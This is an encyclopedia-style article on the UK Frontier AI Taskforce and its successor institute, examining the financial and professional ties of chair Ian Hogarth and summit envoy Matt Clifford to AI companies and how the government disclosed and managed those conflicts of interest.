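# Ties between AI companies and the people who ran and advised the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

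## The Taskforce, the summit team and the people in charge

The British government under Rishi Sunak set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, with an initial £100 million, to test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities. That November, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Taskforce began with almost no technical staff and quickly hired people who already knew the field. A technology investor chaired it, and a start-up investor was one of the two envoys who prepared the summit. Its researchers and advisers included former employees of AI companies and members of the AI safety community (the researchers, non-profits and funders who work on severe risks from advanced AI). Several of these people had ties to developers, the companies that train the most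 advanced models (chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023). Critics argued that the ties gave private interests undue influence over public policy. The government replied that it had measures to manage any conflicts of interest.

### Purpose, money and names

Ministers first mentioned the unit in March 2023 and announced funding for it on 24 April, under the name Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is an AI system that learns from a huge amount of text, images or other data and can then do many different tasks; ChatGPT runs on one. At that point the plan was at least as much about industry as about safety. According to that day's government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the unit would build national capability in the technology, spread its use through the economy and public services, and promote safety. The money would go into infrastructure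 and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months.

Eight weeks later, on 18 June, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers announced the chair and made safety research in the run-up to the summit a key focus for the coming months. Because the two were announced together, the timing doesn't show whether Hogarth caused the shift in emphasis towards safety or was appointed because of it.

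The unit took its second name, Frontier AI Taskforce, on 7 September 2023. "Frontier AI" means, roughly, the most capable systems at a given time, though officials conceded that people dispute the term. Ministers told Parliament, in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name acknowledged the unit's role in evaluating risk at that frontier. The unit kept its older aims on paper. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 28 September, the AI minister Viscount Camrose (2023) still listed the safe deployment of AI in the public and private sectors alongside the evaluation of risk. He added that the Taskforce was not competing with the companies to build frontier models.

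Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in late October and launched it on 2 November. Only the Taskforce's safety research and testing continued under the new name. As *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains, the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as ordinary policy work. Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board carried over.

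Emran Mian, the DSIT director general responsible for digital technologies, told MPs six days after the summit that the £100 million was the total for two financial years, 2023–24 and 2024–25. His evidence is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The government promised to repeat the 2024–25 allocation each year for the rest of the decade, provided the Institute could show that it still needed the money.

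On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the Institute's work would not change, but the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias, even though the 2023 launch paper had put biased outputs among the things the Institute would probably evaluate first.

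In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and created a new "AI Taskforce" with a remit for economic growth, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. This is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce, but its leader, Ollie Ilott, was also director of the earlier body, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

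### "Marking their own homework"

The case for the Taskforce rested on model evaluation. An evaluation is a systematic check of what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards hold, such as whether it would help someone plan a biological attack or can deceive its operators. DSIT says it is not a pass/fail test. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". This British phrase for pupils who grade themselves became the government's standard explanation, and Sunak used it at his closing press conference at Bletchley.

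Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two summit representatives, gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a fuller version of the argument. OpenAI finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, largely with its own staff and a few contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible but doubted it would happen again. OpenAI had then been the only significant company with a chatbot of this kind, and competition would now create very large commercial pressure to release the next version early. He also said that companies lack a state's secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats, so they cannot adequately test for some risks. Mian added that the science of evaluation was so young that there was a strong case for funding it publicly.

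The government, however, had hardly anyone who could do the work. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by the research team's total years of frontier AI experience, which reached 50 in early September and 150 by 30 October, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) issued its second progress report. This measure favours hiring from the few places where people could gain that experience: AI companies, some university groups and a handful of safety non-profits. To stop the companies from grading themselves, the government therefore had to recruit partly from their former staff.

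### Three bodies, not one

Three bodies were involved, and none of them was responsible for regulating AI. Under a White Paper of March 2023, that remained the job of DSIT's policy officials and existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner. Much of the criticism in 2023 treated everyone involved as a single group. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), an October investigation, described the Taskforce as driving the summit agenda and responsible for the UK's wider AI framework. Byline Times's *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which carried the findings, described an "elite group" at the core of national AI strategy.

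The Taskforce consisted of civil servants and a research team, all inside DSIT. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He held shares in AI companies when he took the post, and he kept his job at Plural. The director, Ollie Ilott, was a career official who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, became research director and kept his university position. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the summit.

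The second body was the external advisory board. Hogarth named its first seven members on 7 September 2023 and said that others would follow.

| Member | Post in September 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | Pioneer of deep learning; shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize |
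| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit | Formerly ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security | 18 years in the civil service, on national security, online harms and crime |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Career in national security |
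| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Former entrepreneur and venture capital investor in early-stage technology |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner; chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | Former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit; chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder | Co-founder and chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies |

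(Hogarth gave the Academy post as Stokes-Lampard's current one; ministers, twelve days later, called her its former chair.)

Three of the seven, Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren, held national security posts in government. None of the seven then worked for a developer, going by the posts that Hogarth listed. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* later called the board's members "industry heavyweights", a rather odd description given those posts. Only Clifford was in business at the time, though Christiano and van Someren had previously worked in industry, Christiano at a developer.

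The summit team was the third body. On 10 August 2023, in the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, ministers named Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's representatives, to bring governments, companies and experts to a shared approach before the autumn. Black had diplomatic experience as Deputy National Security Adviser and as the UK's G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf ahead of a summit. He was on leave from the civil service, holding a fellowship at Oxford. The announcement described Clifford as one of the only people from the private sector to receive a diplomatic role of this kind, and specified that he would act separately from his position at ARIA. DSIT civil servants supported the representatives. Clifford's appointment was temporary, and he told MPs on 8 November that he would finish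 that Friday.

Critics who treated the three bodies as one had some grounds for doing so. Clifford had a part in all of them. He advised ministers on setting up the Taskforce from April, before it had a chair, then ran the summit preparations with Black. From September he was also vice-chair of the board, an appointment that ministers said would "unite" the Taskforce's work with the preparations. The second progress report distinguishes "the Taskforce and Summit teams" but credits them jointly with talks in more than 30 countries. Taskforce researchers also opened the summit's roundtables with demonstrations, on work that Mian acknowledged had mostly not been peer reviewed. The Taskforce thus supplied the evidence from which the discussions started, but it is too strong to say that it drove the summit agenda, since the summit team handled the invitations and negotiations.

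### Who reported to whom, and who could decide

Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, who was Michelle Donelan for most of the period. Spending had a separate line of accountability. A Senior Responsible Officer in DSIT oversaw the Taskforce's civil servants and reported to the department's Permanent Secretary, Sarah Munby, who as Accounting Officer answered to Parliament for the department's spending. DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for everything else. The Prime Minister appointed Clifford and Black.

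It is less clear how much the chair could decide on his own. In June the government promised him and the Taskforce "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce that had bought the UK's COVID-19 vaccines. By September the government's position was that the unit would move fast but follow the same rules as the rest of government, with Treasury controls on its spending. Munby (2023) told a House of Lords committee by letter that the department's normal procedures for conflicts of interest also applied to the Taskforce. Hogarth certainly shaped the hiring and, by Mian's account, built the advisory board around himself. He probably had some role in contracts too. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records his promise to stand aside from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, which he would hardly have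 needed to make if he had no part in procurement.

The advisers had much less formal power. Ministers said that the board would "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work, and BusinessCloud reported that members would share advice in their own fields. Neither description includes a vote, a budget or a veto, so an adviser could recommend a line of research or warn against one, but could not commission or fund research or sign an agreement with a company. In October 2023 an MP asked for the terms of reference of the Taskforce and of the AI Council, an older advisory body whose members' terms had ended. In his answer, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the DSIT minister Paul Scully (2023) gave the length of a Council member's term but no terms of reference for the Taskforce. Some board members did hold real authority through their other posts, Keast-Butler as head of GCHQ and Clifford as the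 Prime Minister's representative.

The Taskforce and its successor, the Institute, had no power over the developers. DSIT's launch paper states that the Institute is not a regulator, will not determine government regulation, will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. If a developer gained influence through the people in these bodies, it could only have affected the choices they could make or inform: which risks to study, whom to hire and pay, whom to invite to Bletchley, and what to tell ministers about the technology.

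The ties between these people and the companies were of six kinds:

- Money: Hogarth owned shares in AI companies, Anthropic among them, when he became chair.
- Simultaneous roles: Clifford was chief executive of an investment firm and chair of a public research funder while he prepared the summit.
- Past jobs: some of the Taskforce's researchers, and Christiano on the board, had worked for developers.
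- Shared beliefs: some staff, advisers and partner organisations belonged to the AI safety community, which has drawn much of its funding from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning.
- Access: the Taskforce needed the developers' permission to test models before release.
- Later jobs: by September 2026 Clifford had accepted a senior role at Anthropic, about which the chair of the Commons committee questioned the government in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

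## Conflict of interest: the chair's investments in AI companies

Ian Hogarth's shares were the most direct financial tie between the Taskforce and the companies whose models it wanted to test. The government knew about them when it chose him, and it mentioned in its press notice of 18 June 2023 that he would sell some. The official declaration naming the companies and setting out the terms came sixteen months later, after a House of Lords committee had pressed for more openness.

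### Conflict, bias and wrongdoing

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could affect, or appear to affect, how someone carries out a public duty. Having one does not imply that the person has acted improperly. DSIT applies the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies to its appointees. Under this code, they must declare any private interests of their own or their close family, financial or not, that may conflict, or appear to conflict, with their public duties.

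In a letter to the Lords committee, Munby (2023), DSIT's Permanent Secretary, wrote of "actual, potential or perceived" interests. She did not define these terms, but a shareholding illustrates the usual distinction. The chair of a testing body who owns shares in an AI company has an actual conflict when deciding whether to give that company a contract. The conflict is potential if the company's business is currently outside the body's work but could later fall within it. A perceived conflict exists when a reasonable outsider would suspect that a private interest is affecting decisions, whether or not it is. Someone who has sold every share but told nobody may still have a perceived conflict, which only disclosure can remove.

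Bias is a leaning in someone's judgement, and it can exist without a private interest. On 12 September 2023 a peer asked Hogarth whether the promise of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, was hype or reality. He replied that they were underhyped, because exponential growth always takes people by surprise, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). That belief may well have helped make him an AI investor, and selling his shares would not change it.

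The committee did not accuse Hogarth of breaking any rule, for example by hiding a holding, steering a contract for private gain or passing confidential information to a business partner. It commended his commitment to public service in its report.

### Five companies

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies. He told the Lords that this had worried him most about taking the post. At the start, he and Munby went through every investment he had made, identified those within the Taskforce's scope and agreed how to deal with them. Munby wrote that the review covered direct and indirect holdings, and that each measure depended on the nature of both the business and the holding. Hogarth and Munby signed a joint statement of the terms.

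DSIT later published the principal terms. It named four companies that fell directly within scope, and a fifth that did not:

| Company | Business | Within scope? | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer of the Claude models | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Conjecture | London start-up working on how to control advanced AI | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera | Swiss start-up selling tools that protect AI applications from attack | Yes | Sold his shares |
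| Stability AI | London developer best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion | Yes | Arranged to receive no personal financial gain |
| Faculty | London company that builds AI systems for businesses and government | No | Sold his shares |

The June press notice had described the relevant companies as those building foundation models or safety tools for them. Firms that merely used AI in their products fell outside this scope, which may look narrow because it covered only four of the more than 50 companies. Including the makers of safety tools was sensible because, if the Taskforce persuaded ministers and businesses to worry more about AI security, demand for products like Lakera's would probably rise even if the government never bought any.

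Rules that helped one of the four companies Hogarth had invested in could easily have hurt another, so nobody can identify from his portfolio a single policy that would have made him richer. Anthropic, for example, keeps its models closed, whereas Stability AI has released many of its models for others to download and adapt. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, gave evidence alongside Hogarth on 12 September and urged the government to support open models across the economy as well as the few frontier developers around San Francisco.

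Brooks also told the committee that his company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. The remark may have been ordinary courtesy, but it shows how a perceived conflict arises. DSIT's declaration, which included an entry on Stability AI, came thirteen months later, so a listener who knew of the investment had no official account at the time of what Hogarth had done about it.

DSIT has not explained why Stability AI needed a separate arrangement. Shareholders in a private company often need a willing buyer, the company's consent or both before they can sell, and either requirement might have prevented a sale. The phrase "no personal financial gain" is also unclear. The arrangement works as well as a sale if Hogarth will receive nothing from the shares, but if he can recover what he paid without making a profit, he still has some interest in the company's survival.

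The chair went further on Faculty than the scope test required. Faculty sells AI services to government, so his investment was clearly likely to raise awkward questions, whether or not the company built foundation models.

Hogarth also declared other financial interests to the Permanent Secretary that DSIT considered unrelated to the Institute's work. DSIT applied no measures to these and, apart from the companies of which he is a director, did not name them. It treated the investments of his spouse, who runs the carbon-removal start-up Supercritical, in the same way. Outsiders therefore have to trust DSIT's judgement that these interests were unrelated. That judgement could change, and Munby promised regular checks as the Taskforce's scope and programme developed.

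### The June 2023 price

Selling shares in a private company takes time, and the seller can profit from the delay if the price is rising. DSIT dealt with this by calculating the price as of June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, and disregarding the price at the point of sale. (The declaration puts his start on 12 June in one place and 14 June in another. The discrepancy would matter only if one of the companies had changed sharply in value over those two days.)

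In a hypothetical example, an investor buys shares in an AI company for £20,000 in 2021. They are worth £100,000 in June 2023, when he becomes chair of a public body, and £160,000 in December, when he completes the sale. In an ordinary sale he would receive £160,000. Under DSIT's rule he receives £100,000, and the buyer gets the benefit of the other £60,000. His profit is £80,000 instead of £140,000.

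The rule removes any gain from events after the appointment, including events the chair could influence. It also removes the incentive to sell slowly. If the rule applied from the start, as DSIT's account implies, the date of the sale hardly matters, because the investor in the example could no longer gain from a rising share price after June, even though he legally owned the shares until December.

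Hogarth's evidence on 12 September implied that the sales were unfinished, and on 19 October Munby wrote that she and Hogarth were still "putting in place" the measures. Between those dates, on 25 September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. DSIT gave no dates for the sales, so Hogarth may have sold his Anthropic shares before the announcement. If he had not, the rule stopped him from profiting from the deal.

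Taken literally, the rule DSIT briefly describes would also protect a seller from a loss if the shares had fallen in value and someone would still pay the old price. The declaration does not name the buyers, who benefited from any rise in value.

The seller keeps whatever he gained before his appointment, which is £80,000 in the example. That seems fair, since he had no public duty when he made it. He also keeps his relationships with the founders, who remember him as an early backer, and he may want to invest with them again.

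Hogarth told the Lords in 2023 that the sales had been "reasonably expensive", and that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported that it could soon reach $900 billion. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that the decision hadn't been trivial. By his own account he has missed out on at least $10 million, according to *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* (Kornaraki, 2026), published around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company's valuation touched $2 trillion.

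The $10 million figure is a poor measure of how large his conflict was in 2023. Anthropic's valuation had risen about 500-fold since the beginning of that year, so a stake worth $20,000 then would have grown to $10 million if it had kept pace. His stake was probably worth more than $20,000, because new share issues dilute existing shares and because Hogarth gave the $10 million only as a minimum. DSIT did not publish the size of any of his holdings.

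### Recusal, confidentiality and Plural

Hogarth promised to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving any company in which he held a financial interest, so the promise still had a purpose after he had sold the shares that were in scope. A chair can also affect a company's fortunes by choosing which risks to study or by advising ministers, but the published terms do not mention recusal from either.

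He also agreed not to share non-public information from his role with his outside interests. The head of a body that tests unreleased models may learn how capable the next generation is or which developer has weak safeguards, and either would be valuable to a venture capitalist like him. The promise is hard to check because outsiders cannot see what partners in a private firm tell one another.

Hogarth is a general partner at Plural. General partners run a venture capital fund, choose its investments and normally take a share of its profits. DSIT allowed him to continue his normal business there, provided that he took no part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope. The same sentence of the declaration also covers "any direct economic interest in such companies", except where he counts as a minority passive investor in a collective fund (roughly,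 someone with a small share of a fund that other people control). This clumsy wording could mean that Hogarth gives up any direct stake in those companies, or only that he takes no part in decisions about one. On either reading, he appears free to keep a small indirect interest.

These terms guard reasonably well against the risk that he might use knowledge from government to choose Plural's investments, but less well against the risk that his decisions in government might raise the value of investments Plural already held. His partners could still invest in AI companies, and Plural would still profit if those companies did well.

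Some of his directorships show how much depends on where the department drew the line. DSIT listed him as a director of Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and of Oriole Networks, which is developing optical connections for AI data centres. It named neither among the investments that fell directly within scope. Neither company builds foundation models, so the decision is defensible, but Oriole's potential customers presumably include companies that do, or that rent computing power to them. (His other directorships include a nuclear fusion company, Proxima Fusion, and a quantum software company, Phasecraft, which he chairs.)

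The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, raised Plural at the September hearing. She asked how Hogarth was managing his conflicts, "particularly the business that is still investing" in start-ups' new technologies. He described the review of his own investments and the sales, but did not mention Plural. The June press notice had also referred only to "personal holdings".

### Sixteen months to publication

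The notice of 18 June 2023 set no deadline for completing the measures, which were to take effect from the start of Hogarth's role. At the September hearing, Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the steps it had taken, for Hogarth's protection as much as anyone's. Hogarth welcomed the idea, but thought there was a reason to wait until the sales were complete, since the companies were commercial organisations. He said he and Munby had both tried to be "whiter than white".

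Ten days later, on 22 September, Stowell wrote to Munby for more information. Munby replied on 19 October, outlining the department's procedure. She refused to publish the joint statement because it was commercially sensitive, but offered a meeting instead.

Commercial sensitivity was a fair reason to withhold prices, and perhaps the names of the companies, while Hogarth was still selling, because a buyer who knows that someone has to sell can bargain harder. But it was a poor reason to withhold the promise of confidentiality, the rule on procurement and the terms for Plural, which DSIT could have published in October 2023 without revealing anything about a sale.

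The committee discussed the case with Munby in private, and Stowell wrote to her again on 30 November. On 2 February 2024 the committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, which cites that second letter in support of more transparency from the outset. Paragraphs 50 to 57 deal with conflicts of interest. The committee wanted the government to bring in more outside experts, and accepted that many of those from the private sector would have significant financial conflicts. It used Hogarth's case as its example, and cited his personal website and Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups, as sources for his investments.

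The committee was favourable towards Hogarth himself. It acknowledged his financial loss and the heightened scrutiny he faced, and was reassured by how seriously the government took the matter. It saw "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the changes in government policy that followed, which is weaker than finding that no link existed. The committee had questioned Hogarth and met Munby, but its account of the case does not mention the committee examining individual decisions.

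The committee criticised DSIT for setting no deadline for publicly confirming that the measures were complete, and for giving too little information about what they were. It warned that the perception of conflicts could undermine confidence in the integrity of the government's AI work. It recommended that, for high-profile AI roles, the government publish more about the types of measure and confirm within six months of an appointment that they were complete. It did not ask for every detail, and acknowledged that privacy had to be taken into account.

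The government's formal response followed on 2 May 2024, according to the list of documents in UK Parliament's *Large language models*. DSIT first published Hogarth's declaration on 18 October 2024. Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October, and the inquiry closed in November.

Under the committee's six-month timetable, the public would have had confirmation by mid-December 2023, ten months before the declaration appeared. DSIT had known about the committee's interest since September 2023, although it could reply that nobody had proposed such a timetable when it appointed Hogarth. The document it eventually published is only a few pages long and gives no prices or buyers.

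Disclosure remained uneven in other cases. Someone had to ask for Matt Clifford's declaration through a freedom of information request, which the UK government later published. Ministers were faster by September 2026. When Clifford's new job at Anthropic raised questions about his post at ARIA, the science minister, McDonald (2026), set out the safeguards in a letter to MPs sixteen days after the job was announced.

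### After the listed term

Hogarth's first term lasted eighteen months. On the day DSIT published the declaration, Krupa and Hersey (2024) noticed the end date and reported in *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December* that the Institute's work could face disruption. DSIT then reappointed him and, in February 2025, updated the declaration to show a term ending on 9 December 2025.

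He stayed on after that date. In May 2026 the New York Times described him as chair of the AI Security Institute, and the Institute's website still listed him as chair that June. It is less certain who held the post by the autumn, because the Cabinet Office's 23 September announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not mention a chair.

The February 2025 version of the declaration does not cover this later period. In November 2026, Plural closed its largest fund so far, of €1 billion, to invest in fields that include AI infrastructure, according to Disrupts' *Plural raises €1bn fund to back European frontier tech champions*. If Hogarth was still chair by then, a current declaration would be more useful, because someone has to judge how the new fund's companies relate to the Institute's work.

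### Was selling the shares enough?

The sales almost completely removed the possibility that Hogarth would profit personally from Anthropic, Conjecture or Lakera, mainly because the price was fixed. This is slightly less certain for Stability AI because details of the arrangement are lacking. His willingness to give up the Anthropic shares also counts against the idea that he took the job to make money from them, since he could have kept them and stayed out of government.

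His public views are weaker evidence. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he argued in the Financial Times for slowing down the race to build what he called "God-like AI", which sounds like an argument against his own investments. But more concern about safety could also benefit Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer, and Lakera, which sells protective tools. His opinion is consistent with both sincere worry and financial interest, so we probably can't tell from it which motivated him.

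The sales did not resolve the potential conflict over Plural, because Hogarth still had a career in venture capital to return to full-time. Founders choose their investors as well as the other way round, so an investor in that position has reason to stay on good terms with successful AI companies in general, including those in which he owns nothing. DSIT's published terms deal with particular companies and don't cover this kind of interest. The terms McDonald described for Clifford in 2026 were broader. They required Clifford to stand aside from decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and they ruled out new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic while he remained chair. Clifford's tie was stronger, though, because he was taking a job with a developer, whereas Hogarth had sold his shares in one.

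Friendship and loyalty are harder to deal with. The code of conduct covers non-financial as well as financial interests, so it could in principle require someone to declare a close relationship with the founder of a company under test. Hogarth's entry under "any other relevant interests" reads "None declared". This may mean that he had no such relationships, or that neither he nor the department thought an investor's acquaintance with founders belonged on the form. The second explanation is quite plausible, because his entry for previous employment and outside roles also reads "None declared", although he had co-founded and run Songkick.

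## Public and private roles held at once: Matt Clifford and the summit

Throughout the preparations for the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford negotiated on the Prime Minister's behalf while he was still chief executive of Entrepreneur First, an investment firm whose backers included two of DeepMind's founders. He therefore had obligations to both the government and the firm. This kind of conflict is harder to deal with than a shareholding, because an official who sells shares removes most of the conflict of interest, as Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic.

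### Why a second job differs from a shareholding

Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must act in the way they think most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its shareholders. Shareholders can gain or lose from what the company does, but they have no obligation to help it. Someone doing public work must put the public interest first. A director's duty and a public duty usually don't conflict, and when they do, the normal remedy is recusal.

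Recusal works less well when the conflict comes from confidential information. A summit envoy might learn in confidence that a large developer will soon give away something that ten start-ups now sell. He must not tell his investment firm, but he will still know it if he goes back to choosing start-ups for the firm a month later. Selling his own shares would not help. He would have to stay out of the firm's investment decisions until the information was out of date.

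### Four positions in 2023

| Position | Whom he served | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit | The Prime Minister | August to November 2023 |
| Vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board | The Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute | From September 2023 |
| Chair of ARIA | ARIA, a public research funder | From ARIA's founding to 2026 |
| Co-founder and chief executive of Entrepreneur First | The firm and its shareholders | Co-founder in 2011; chief executive until December 2023 |

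The UK government presented the overlap between his public roles as a sign of coordination.

Clifford's position at ARIA gave him no private reason to favour a company, though ARIA had its own interest in AI research. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024) lists one of its programme directors, David Dalrymple, as an unpaid adviser to the Taskforce. When the UK government promised in August 2023 to keep the summit role separate from ARIA, it gave no similar assurance about Entrepreneur First, the only one of the four bodies run for profit.

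### Designing the Taskforce, then taking leave

Clifford worked on the Taskforce before he had any formal position in it. TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) reports that he helped design it in the spring of 2023, but Clifford writes on his website that he led the design work.

On either account, Clifford helped decide what sort of body the taskforce would be. The model was the Vaccine Taskforce, which had been chaired by Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who also sat on ARIA's board. That model made it natural to look for a chair like Hogarth, although this doesn't mean that Clifford chose him. AI start-ups of the kind Clifford invested in also had an interest in the procurement money in the April plan.

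DSIT's official list of his appointments and interests, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, has no entry for this work. The earliest appointment listed began on 1 August 2023, about seven weeks after Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair. Clifford therefore seems to have helped design a £100 million public body while he was chief executive of an investment firm, and before DSIT had given him an appointment to which it could attach conditions.

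Clifford was "on sabbatical from EF" (Entrepreneur First) during the summit preparations, according to his website, and The Citizens reported the sabbatical in October 2023. But DSIT has not published the terms of the sabbatical, so outsiders cannot tell whether Entrepreneur First kept paying him, whether he still saw its board papers or whether colleagues could ask his opinion of a start-up.

The start of the sabbatical is also unclear. On 8 November Clifford told MPs that he had arrived at the department ten weeks earlier, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). That would be around the end of August, four weeks after his appointment officially began. His website links the sabbatical only to the summit, so he was probably still working at the firm when he helped design the Taskforce.

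Leave of this kind reduces the risk that someone will pass on information or choose investments with government business in mind, but it does less to prevent divided loyalty. Clifford remained chief executive and knew he would soon be back at work. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, introduced him as chief executive at the hearing.

### Entrepreneur First's investors

Entrepreneur First, now called Entrepreneurs First, recruits people who want to start a technology company, helps them find a co-founder and invests in the companies they form. In June 2022 it raised $158 million (about £130 million). The investors included Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind, according to Tech.eu's *A who's who of founders-turned-investors pump $158 million into London's Entrepreneur First* (2022).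 Hassabis and Suleyman had already invested in 2017, as The Citizens pointed out, and Entrepreneurs First still named both as backers in March 2026.

By the time of the summit, Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, and Suleyman had left to co-found another developer, Inflection AI. Both companies were among the nine that agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models.

Because the two founders had invested in Clifford's firm, he had a duty to make money for them while he negotiated with their companies on the Prime Minister's behalf. He also had a practical reason to keep their goodwill, since a firm like his needs to raise money again every few years. The investment did not give him a share in DeepMind's profits.

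The Citizens exaggerated in calling him "deep in Google money". Hassabis and Suleyman invested as individuals, alongside many others, and Suleyman had left Google before the 2022 round. The group had better reason to ask what part Clifford's existing connections had played in his selection. TIME partly answers that question, reporting that he was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies and believed he could bridge the gap between government and industry. He told the magazine that governments had protocols for talking to one another but, until 2023, none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Knowing the companies' leaders thus helped qualify him for the job, but it was also a source of conflict.

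Clifford's account of the guest list is evidence against favouritism. He told MPs that seven of the nine developers at the second day's session came from the list of companies that had agreed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. The British organisers added Mistral, a French company that releases open models, and Elon Musk's AI company. Google and Inflection were already on the American list, so neither needed Clifford's help to be invited.

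### "Patient, but not infinitely patient"

At the same hearing, the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the new AI Safety Institute. He replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". When asked whether he would like to work there, he said he would support the institute in whatever way it requested, "consistent with my responsibilities to my shareholders".

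The first answer was at least partly a joke, but the second describes a director's position accurately. Clifford was still vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board when he gave it, so his responsibilities to Entrepreneur First limited what he could do for a public body he was already advising. Neither he nor Butler mentioned in this exchange that the shareholders included the head of Google DeepMind.

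Later in the hearing the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher asked how to leave room for small companies that build services on other companies' models. Clifford said he could almost answer better with "my normal private sector hat on", since his day job was helping entrepreneurs build technology companies, mostly in AI. He then defended the government's approach, under which the few companies that train very powerful models would bear the burden of safety testing and small firms would be left to their work.

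There is a good case for this approach, since a start-up can't spend what OpenAI spends on testing. The government had also set out much of it in its White Paper of March 2023, before Clifford had a summit role. But it suited Clifford very well as an investor in hundreds of small companies. These start-ups were probably a larger private interest than his DeepMind backers, on whom critics concentrated in 2023. Their interests sometimes differed from the developers', because a company that builds on someone else's model wants that model to be cheap and safe, and may be happy for its supplier to face more scrutiny.

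Clifford also told MPs that the organisers had asked countries not to nominate experts with "big commercial interests" for the international scientific report on AI that the summit had commissioned. The government did not apply this rule to Clifford, its own summit representative. One reasonable defence is that the scientists had to judge evidence, while Clifford had to persuade companies and governments to agree to something. Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, told PoliticsHome that the work of Clifford and Hogarth was part of the reason the summit had succeeded.

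### Investments in common with the Taskforce's chair

DSIT's list of Clifford's interests also includes investments in Plural Platform, Hogarth's fund business, and in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chairs. Taavet Hinrikus, who co-founded Plural with Hogarth, invested in the 2022 round of Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First.

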